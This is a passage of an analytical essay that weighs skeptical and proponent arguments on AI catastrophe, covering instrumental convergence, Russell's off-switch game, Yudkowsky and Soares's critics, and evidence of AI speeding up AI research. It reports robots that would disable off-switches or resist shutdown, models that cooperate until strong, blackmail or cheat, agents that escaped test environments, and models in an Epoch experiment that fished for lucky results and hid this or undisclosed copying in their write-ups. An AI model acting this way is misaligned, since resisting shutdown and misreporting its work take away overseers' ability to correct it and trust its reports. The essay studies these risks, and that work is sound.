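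Another difficulty is that separate abilities may improve together when AI models get more resources. GPT-6 had far more computing power, data and money behind it than GPT-2, which could have raised many abilities at once. Similarly, reading and running speed both improve between the ages of six and sixteen, so the best readers across a whole school will be among the fastest runners, though this may not be true within one class. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that three factors accounted for about 97 percent of the differences between dozens of language models on standard benchmarks, and that the first looked like general capability. But their models varied enormously in size, so the same problem applies. Comparing models that used the same amount of computing, or training a model on one skill and measuring the others, would be more informative. Alexander says that skills often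 improve without anyone specifically training them. If that holds up under such tests, it is much better evidence for him than the correlations are.

Abilities that go together in people also don't always go together in models. Almost anyone who can contribute to research mathematics can load a dishwasher, but the models that Artificial Analysis tested in November mostly couldn't when controlling a simulated robot. So we can't infer from a model's proof about fluids that it would be good at running a company or winning a war.

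A proponent of AI risk needs to show less than Alexander tries to. If more computing raises most abilities together, it hardly matters whether one mechanism is responsible. And a program could be dangerous with a fairly short list of abilities, say breaking into computers, persuading people, planning and doing research. If intelligence is a collection of tools, as Pinker thinks, a system good at mathematics may not be good at all of these, but it could be. Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, recalls the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's long list of ways to be intelligent, which includes "cunning" as well as "prudent" and "wise". A machine that was cunning but neither prudent nor wise would be worrying.

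The other half of Pinker's point, about observation and experiment, seems stronger. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer. Mathematics has no such delays, which may be partly why AI has advanced so quickly there. An AI trying to redesign biology or predict an election would have to wait for results too, though it could read everything already published, choose better experiments and run many at once. This is a good argument against a machine going from clever to all-powerful in an afternoon, but a weaker one against a machine that is merely better informed than its opponents, since a fraudster doesn't need to be omniscient to empty someone's bank account.

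### Goals, safety engineering and the power supply

Even if a machine were capable of taking over, Pinker asks why it would want to. Since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he has argued that people project the ambitions of dominant males onto a tool. In his view, humans evolved intelligence together with a taste for power because natural selection is competitive, but an engineer can build intelligence without that taste. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that this misses the actual worry, instrumental convergence. They argued that resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a machine could seek them without any lust for power. According to Robbins, Alexander adds that machines can end up with goals their builders never intended, because training generalises in the wrong way or rewards a shortcut.

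Pinker also objects to the best-known AI doom story, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including us. He finds it absurd that a machine could be smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to realise that its owners didn't mean this. That is a fair objection to the story, since a language model today will correctly answer whether a paperclip company wants its customers dead. But a trained system may understand perfectly what people intended and still pursue something else, because what it pursues depends on what its training rewarded. Similarly, a student who cheats in an exam usually knows that the teacher wanted them to learn the subject.

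Pinker also trusts engineers, who don't normally hand over control to a device before testing it. He cites the ground-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the current before it can kill someone who has touched a live wire. This is a good example of safety engineering, but it is awkward for his argument because the interrupter came in the 1960s, about eighty years after companies started wiring homes. American building codes began to require it in homes in the 1970s. Over those decades, engineers learned from a great many fires and electrocutions. If AI accidents are like house fires, he is probably right that we will learn to prevent them. Proponents fear an accident from which nobody gets to learn, and we can't tell from the record of electrical safety whether there will be one.

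In the November essay, by Robbins's account, Pinker argues that AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce protects against an apocalypse. An AI that killed everyone would soon shut down, at the first failure at a power station. Alexander replies that people will hand over that power themselves. In *AI 2027* the AI waits until it has its own factories and solar panels before it attacks. So the protection Pinker describes is real, but it lasts only as long as people keep running the mines, chip plants and power stations. It is a reason for calm now, but worth checking again every few years. The robots that couldn't manage a dishwasher suggest that it will last for some time yet.

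### Adding up the odds

Pinker dislikes the method of reasoning behind these scenarios. In an email reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic supports his objection. A scenario with five steps, each 70 percent likely given the ones before, has about a 17 percent chance of happening, even though every step sounds likely.

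This argument works very well against *AI 2027* as a detailed prophecy but less well against the general worry, because a catastrophe could come about in more than one way. If there were three independent routes, each as long and as doubtful as the first, the chance that at least one leads to disaster would be 42 percent. But the routes would share steps, such as building the superintelligence, so the true figure would be between 17 and 42 percent. All these numbers are invented, and Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". Small changes to them also matter a lot. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the 17 percent would become about 33 percent and the 42 percent about 70 percent.

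He has a point, but a confident "no" also reflects a mood. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 1 percent or 30, we should say that we don't know, and even a 1 percent chance would deserve some money and attention. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) made this reply to Pinker's earlier complaint that the subject wastes resources. That complaint assumes the risk isn't serious, which is what it needs to prove.

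### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more systematic alternative to the doom scenarios. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They clarified in a guide to the essay later that year that "normal" doesn't mean minor.

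Much of their case rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, a few people try the products, and then whole industries reorganise around them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the building. People also have good reason to be slow, as they are, in adopting new tools where mistakes can kill. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked it in 2021, it missed two thirds of the cases.

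Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have little more natural ability than people had 10,000 years ago, but tools and institutions have made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between an AI and people who have AI, rather than between an AI and an unaided person. They name two tasks at which they don't expect AI to do much better than trained people: forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander lists forecasting among the skills that have improved with each generation of models, though that improvement doesn't show that AI can beat a good team of forecasters.

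Their last main argument is that control doesn't depend on solving alignment. Banks limit what each clerk can sign, keep records and send in auditors, so they don't have to rely on their clerks' good character. A company can likewise let an AI agent that handles invoices read the accounts but not make payments, and have a second system flag anything odd. Companies also have commercial reasons to take such precautions. The robot-taxi firm Cruise lost its Californian permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later gave up the business, while the more careful Waymo kept growing.

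This is the most useful of the skeptical positions because people can act on it, but it holds only if they do. The agents that got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have as much expertise and reason to be careful as anyone. The argument about slow adoption also has a gap. Hospitals adopt AI slowly, but programmers adopted coding agents within a couple of years, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, slow adoption in places like hospitals won't delay it much.

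In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, roughly an AI that can do whatever human experts can. They also agreed that if strong AGI came into use in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Both sides said that alignment was unsolved and that nobody should yet put AI in charge of critical systems. Their main remaining disagreement is about how soon strong AGI will come, if it comes.

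### Marcus and Kelly

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Coxon two days after the resignation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against smears and believes his account of what people inside the companies think, but doesn't think their technical skill makes them experts on how the world works. He thinks AI already causes real harm, but that machines aren't trying to take over and won't be any time soon. They aren't superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually. He also believes that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, against the wishes of many who took part in it.

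Marcus's main objection is that even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, and nobody managed to unplug it, it is unclear how it would kill everyone. People live on every continent, in submarines and in deserts, and they would fight back. Marcus says he has never seen a proponent deal with this well. He thinks the best attempt, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is weakest on this point.

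Proponents often answer that an amateur playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But chess has a fixed board and equal armies. In a war, the less intelligent side may start with all the territory and every power station, so the comparison assumes an advantage for the AI that proponents should argue for. Proponents also struggle to satisfy both Marcus and Pinker. Marcus can fairly ask for details if they leave them out, but if they describe each step, as *AI 2027* does, Pinker can multiply the probabilities of the steps to argue that the whole scenario is unlikely.

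Marcus's case against extinction by 2030 is persuasive. It is less persuasive against the other outcome Bostrom counts as an existential risk, in which people survive but permanently lose control. That could happen without a war, and without the machine having to find every last survivor.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, replied to Lanier and the other contributors to the 2014 Edge discussion with a short essay, *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. Kelly argued that AI was not improving exponentially. He said that inputs such as computer chips were growing exponentially, but that nobody had a measure of intelligence to show that the output was. He also argued that people would reprogram any AI that displeased them, that an AI reprogramming itself was the least likely of many scenarios, and that teaching machines ethics would give people a chance to clarify their own.

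Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, now have a partial measure of AI progress. They record how long software tasks take skilled people, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By their figures, which Williams (2026) cites in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This measures software work and not intelligence, as Kelly and Pinker would both say, but that work is still output, and it has grown exponentially. Kelly's confidence that people will simply reprogram a misbehaving AI is now a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control, and depends on how well the controls work.

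### Direction, speed and the word "myth"

Dan Williams, a philosopher who is broadly sympathetic to these skeptics, tries in the same essay to say which doubts are still reasonable. He considers skeptics irresponsible if they call today's models stochastic parrots or fancy autocomplete, deny that the models can do what they visibly do, or keep announcing that progress is about to stop. Responsible skeptics, such as Pinker and Narayanan, accept the rapid progress and don't suppose that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could have. The division is a little unfair to Noë and Bender, whose arguments about meaning can be worth considering however well the models perform, but it does separate people who have looked at the systems recently from people who haven't.

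The responsible skeptics doubt the combined forecast that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best people, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams starts from the point that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest change in history needs very good evidence. But he thinks the best skeptical arguments bear only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and change more gradual. He adds that none of these arguments is conclusive, so even skeptics should want governments to plan for the chance that they are wrong.

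This fits Narayanan and Kapoor very well and Pinker's argument about mechanisms fairly well, but not his argument about motives. The package doesn't include a forecast that AI will be hostile or escape control, so someone could accept all of its forecasts, including the dates, and still expect AI to do as it is told. Whether it will is a separate dispute that a slower timetable doesn't settle.

Speed still matters to that dispute. Auditors, courts and safety engineers learn from experience, which takes years. The methods that made electricity safe have a reasonable chance of working again if capable systems arrive gradually, but may not have time to work if the systems arrive quickly. So if two people agree on where AI is heading, but one expects it to get there in three years and the other in forty, the first can sensibly want an emergency treaty while the second wants better liability law.

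"Myth" is an odd word for this disagreement, though it fits some beliefs, such as the idea that a machine could know everything without running an experiment. Marcus would call extinction by 2030 a myth, but he expects superintelligence eventually. Pinker wants safeguards against real dangers, and Narayanan and Kapoor have signed a statement that alignment is unsolved. Anyone who quotes these skeptics to show that AI risk as a whole is a myth is claiming more than they do.

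## The case that AI can be dangerous without consciousness or malice

Someone can expect superintelligence and still expect it to do what people ask. The proponents' main argument tries to show why it might not. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. AI systems can come to exceed people at most tasks, including the ones that let people control what happens around them.
2. Skill does not fix goals. Almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis.
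3. Many different goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goals unchanged. Proponents call this instrumental convergence.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.

If all four are true, a capable enough system may act against people, and people may be unable to stop it.

None of the premises mentions consciousness, feeling or ill will. The argument requires a system to have a goal only in the sense that it chooses actions by how they affect some outcome. A route planner that picks the fastest way to the airport has a goal in this sense. Noë could accept all four premises and still hold that nothing matters to the machine. Searle thought the fear depended on real malice, which this argument does not assume.

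Words like "can", "almost any" and "may" make the argument hard to reject, but they also leave its conclusion without a probability. Anyone who says AI will probably kill everyone needs stronger premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he said little about why it might not be.

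In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. These actions would help it win, because it can't play while it is off and would win more games with more computing power. It would also protect its goal, because it would win less often if it were reprogrammed to play for draws.

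Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and set out instrumental convergence in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that good behaviour in tests would prove little about a system's goals, because a weak system with bad goals would do best by cooperating until it was strong enough to stop. In its reply to the Edge discussion, MIRI argues that a system would generally protect its goals but might let somebody change them if it trusted that person to do the job better than it could. MIRI doubts that a superhuman AI would ever think this of a human.

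### Russell's reply to Lanier

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered Lanier and the others at Edge in "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Russell concluded that the key idea can come within hours of an authority calling something impossible, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested a gap of centuries.

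The story is a good warning against confident denials, but it shows less about speed than it seems to. Szilard didn't yet know which element would work. Other scientists discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938, and the first self-sustaining chain reaction came in December 1942. Experts have also dismissed many ideas that never worked. Russell agreed that the story proves nothing about AI, but he thought concern required only a convincing argument for a possibility that was more than infinitesimal.

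Russell himself argued that the danger comes from competence at the wrong objective. An AI's decisions can serve the objective people gave it well, but that objective may leave out things they care about. In his mathematical version, if a system controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between farms, x, and a river, y, so that x + y = 100. If its objective is the harvest, which grows with x, the best choice is x = 100 and y = 0, and the river dries up even though harming it was no part of the objective. A rule that y must be at least 30 would save the river, but not other things people forgot to include, such as the groundwater. Russell says "often" because pursuing an objective gives no reason to change variables that don't compete with it.

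Lanier had said that the actuator causes the problem and the algorithm hardly matters. Russell replied that the actuators already exist, because the internet would connect a capable decision-maker to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. In 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research. He wanted researchers to aim instead to build systems that are provably aligned with human values.

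### Fetching the coffee

LeCun has often said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that a machine will protect itself anyway, as a step towards whatever objective it has. His best-known example is a robot sent to fetch coffee.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch first, its expected score is 1. A robot that always chooses the plan with the higher expected score will disable the switch even if it has no fear of death, provided that doing so lowers its score by less than 0.1.

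An obvious remedy is to change the scoring. If the robot loses half a point for disabling the switch, leaving it alone scores 0.9 and disabling it scores 0.5. But the robot could also avoid being switched off by locking the kitchen door or telling its owner that all is well, and each trick would need its own penalty. Designers could instead give the robot a full point whenever somebody switches it off. Both plans then score 1, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

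Russell prefers to make the machine unsure of its objective. In 2016, he and three colleagues showed how this helps, using what they called the off-switch game. Suppose the robot's objective is whatever its owner wants. It assigns an 80 percent chance that the coffee is worth 1 to her and a 20 percent chance that it would harm her, scored as −2. The owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off only if the coffee would harm her. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The robot does better with a working switch because the owner uses it to prevent mistakes. In general, if U is the true value of an action, leaving the decision to a well-informed owner gives an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the E[U] from going ahead regardless.

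The result depends on how much the robot doubts and how good the owner's judgement is:

| Robot's doubt about the coffee | Owner's use of the switch | Score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Switches it off 10% of the time | 0.9 | 1 |
| 20% chance of harm | Always right | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20% chance of harm | Wrong half the time | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2% chance of harm | Wrong 5% of the time | 0.929 | 0.94 |

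With 20 percent doubt, the robot keeps the switch as long as the owner is wrong less than a third of the time. The last row is more worrying, because a robot that has learned a lot about its owner will disable the switch even though she rarely makes mistakes. To keep the switch, it would have to stay unsure enough as it learned. The proposal also depends on training a large language model to have "whatever people really want" as its objective, which developers don't know how to do.

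The calculation changes again if the robot doesn't maximize a score. Suppose it takes the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 0.85. Both plans in the original example qualify, so it has no reason to seek out the switch, though it might still disable the switch if it finds that plan first. If the minimum is 0.95, only the plan that disables the switch qualifies. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best tenth of the actions a person might take. If people in this situation would disable the switch one time in 10,000, the quantilizer would do so at most one time in 1,000.

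A limited goal doesn't remove the danger if the machine still maximizes its chance of reaching that goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be perfectly certain that it has counted correctly, so it could keep using resources to check.

Instrumental convergence applies best to systems that look far ahead and choose the plan with the highest score. A language model that has only been pretrained is not obviously such a system. Reinforcement learning moves it in that direction, and finding out how far requires studying how real agents behave.

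### Skill without the right goals

Kelly, the *Wired* editor, has also argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because people let them. This is a good answer to Kelly, since one species can dominate another without beating it at everything. But it doesn't show that AI will acquire the abilities that dominance requires.

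The best models of late 2026 still lack some of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The claim that AI will exceed people at most tasks is therefore still a forecast, although most skeptics who take AI's power seriously accept some version of it.

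Russell illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing those people. Russell agrees that the program might understand the problems, but says they would be "none of its concern" if its objective left them out.

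Bostrom's thesis is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will be kind simply because it is clever. But it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, not how common they are. To estimate how likely bad goals are, we need to know how training shapes them. Developers don't pick goals at random. A language model learns its skills from human writing, which is full of human values, and people then train it to be helpful.

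### Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) describes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that announced MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity". The book compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced creatures who love ice cream and use contraception, which would have been hard to predict from the selection rule. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will likewise give a powerful AI strange preferences that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that the AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

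Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the outcome, but several of their objections are good. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the same complaint about "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

Barnett and colleagues object first to the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a model, directly adjusts every weight. It is therefore more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. In such cases, they write, "You do get what you train for."

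This greatly weakens the analogy. But although gradient descent can change every weight, it responds only to what the model does during training. Suppose one version of a coding agent aims to write good programs and another aims to make the tests pass. If both aims lead to the same answers on every training task, both versions will get the same scores, and the difference will appear only on a later task where the aims conflict. Upbringing has the same problem, which is why some children who behave well at home behave differently after they leave.

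Barnett and colleagues also examine the book's online list of evidence, which includes models that blackmail, cheat on coding tasks, flatter users or praise Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares see "alien drives" in these behaviours, while Barnett and colleagues answer that they are recognisably human and rare. They seem right that the list supports human faults at least as well as alien ones. However, the general argument requires only that an AI's goals differ from the intended ones, and a superhuman system with ordinary human vices would not be reassuring. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept a mild form of the premise about training, since they name reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible future risks.

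Barnett and colleagues' strongest complaint is that nothing seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that chatbots' good behaviour is not much evidence against it, because developers trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare chatbots to a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. She might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The comparison is a little generous to AI, since we know a great deal about coworkers and what usually motivates them. Still, millions of people use these systems every day in situations that the training data never contained, and friendly behaviour in all those cases must be some evidence against the theory. If Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost no evidence, they should say what they would have expected to see if they were wrong.

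The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work on the first try after that point. Barnett and colleagues see no such sharp division. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but far too weak to take over the world, and that AI systems will also pass through a stage like this, when people can find and correct faults. Developers found and corrected faults from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and the models became much easier to control.

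They are probably right that the stage will exist, but it will help only if it lasts long enough and the faults show during it. GPT-3's faults were easy to see. Faults would be harder to see in a system that behaves well because it can't yet get away with behaving badly. The stage could also be short if AI begins to speed up its own development.

### Does AI speed up its own improvement?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, puts Good's intelligence explosion first in the chain of reasoning behind both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The four premises don't require an explosion, since a system could overtake people slowly and still have the wrong goals. But an explosion would leave people much less time to notice that the goals were wrong.

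The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that AI self-improvement should run into diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later progress takes more work. For example, engineers have doubled the density of computer chips on a fairly steady schedule, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow step, such as building chip factories, can hold up everything else, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in performance.

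Some invented numbers show what the dispute turns on. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its ability takes 12 months. Research then goes twice as fast, but the next doubling needs k times as much of it, so it takes 12 × k/2 months:

| k | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | Progress accelerates |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The pace stays the same |
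| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows |

When k is 1.5, any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to stop them. Good in effect assumed that k is below 2, and Thorstad thinks proponents have not given enough reason to believe that.

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which let METR look at internal data for about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration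 to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. He adds that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability, but the unreleased ones make this hard to believe.

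If the doubling is real, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast.
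2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of the work, and tripling it takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates a factor of roughly ten but calls the estimate very uncertain. She did not work on METR's study or see the redacted material. Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about twelve. Cotra says that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

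Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. The company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concludes from METR's findings that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

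Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved, although AI has automated some parts of the work. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

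These statements may be compatible. The News International describes the self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and this help could be important without having changed the overall pace by October. Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks included no figure, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models can invent training methods by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to invent a method for the later stages of training that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower,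 and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models hid how badly they had done. They reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Two newer models also fell short of the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reconstructing the method, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failures.

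METR and Epoch studied different things, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. METR estimated how much faster a company's models improve when its researchers have AI help, while Epoch tested AI working without people. AI can make a research team much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas and catch the false claims. Anthropic's researchers also had unreleased models stronger than those in Epoch's main test, and Epoch tried AI on only one invention.

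Thorstad's argument is weaker than it was in 2024, but this evidence doesn't refute it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. We also can't infer k from one year at double speed, because the pace would have risen when AI first became useful to researchers whether returns diminish quickly or slowly. If k is well above 2, the pace should level off or fall as the easy ideas run out, unless additional people or computing power make up the difference.

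## Do the models only repeat patterns? Evidence from tests and mathematics

The proponents' first premise, that AI can come to exceed people at most tasks, would be hard to defend if language models could only repeat patterns from their training data. A good test score doesn't show that they can do more, because a model can reach a right answer in different ways. It may recall the answer, or it may apply a known method to a new case, as a child who has learned long division can divide two new numbers. It may also find something nobody knew before.

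A model that recalls a published solution can seem to have solved the problem itself. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the solutions were only later rediscovered or checked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. This was a useful literature search. To rule out recall, testers have to alter the questions or use ones whose answers aren't public.

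### Changed questions and larger puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers turned 100 questions from a well-known set of school word problems into templates. The set was probably in many models' training data. From each template, the researchers generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly dropped.

A second change, adding an irrelevant clause to each problem, lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. On problems like this, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell by 17.5 percentage points and the weakest model's by more than 65.

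This is pattern matching in the skeptics' sense. The models had apparently learned that every number in a word problem gets used. Children also learn this. When French researchers around 1980 told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most calculated an answer. So the mistake shows that a learner is relying on a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the learner can never learn better.

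In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the third peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Close to that size they also began to write less. Telling them the method barely improved their results.

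The main objection is that large puzzles may have tested how much the models could write. A puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, as the table assumes, the solution would take about 328,000 tokens, and the models had room for about 64,000. The table's last column shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

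| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

So the objection holds for 15 disks, but the models were already failing at around ten, where the answer would have fitted easily. The last column suggests another explanation, LeCun's point that errors multiply. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a small test in which the same kinds of models had to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens.

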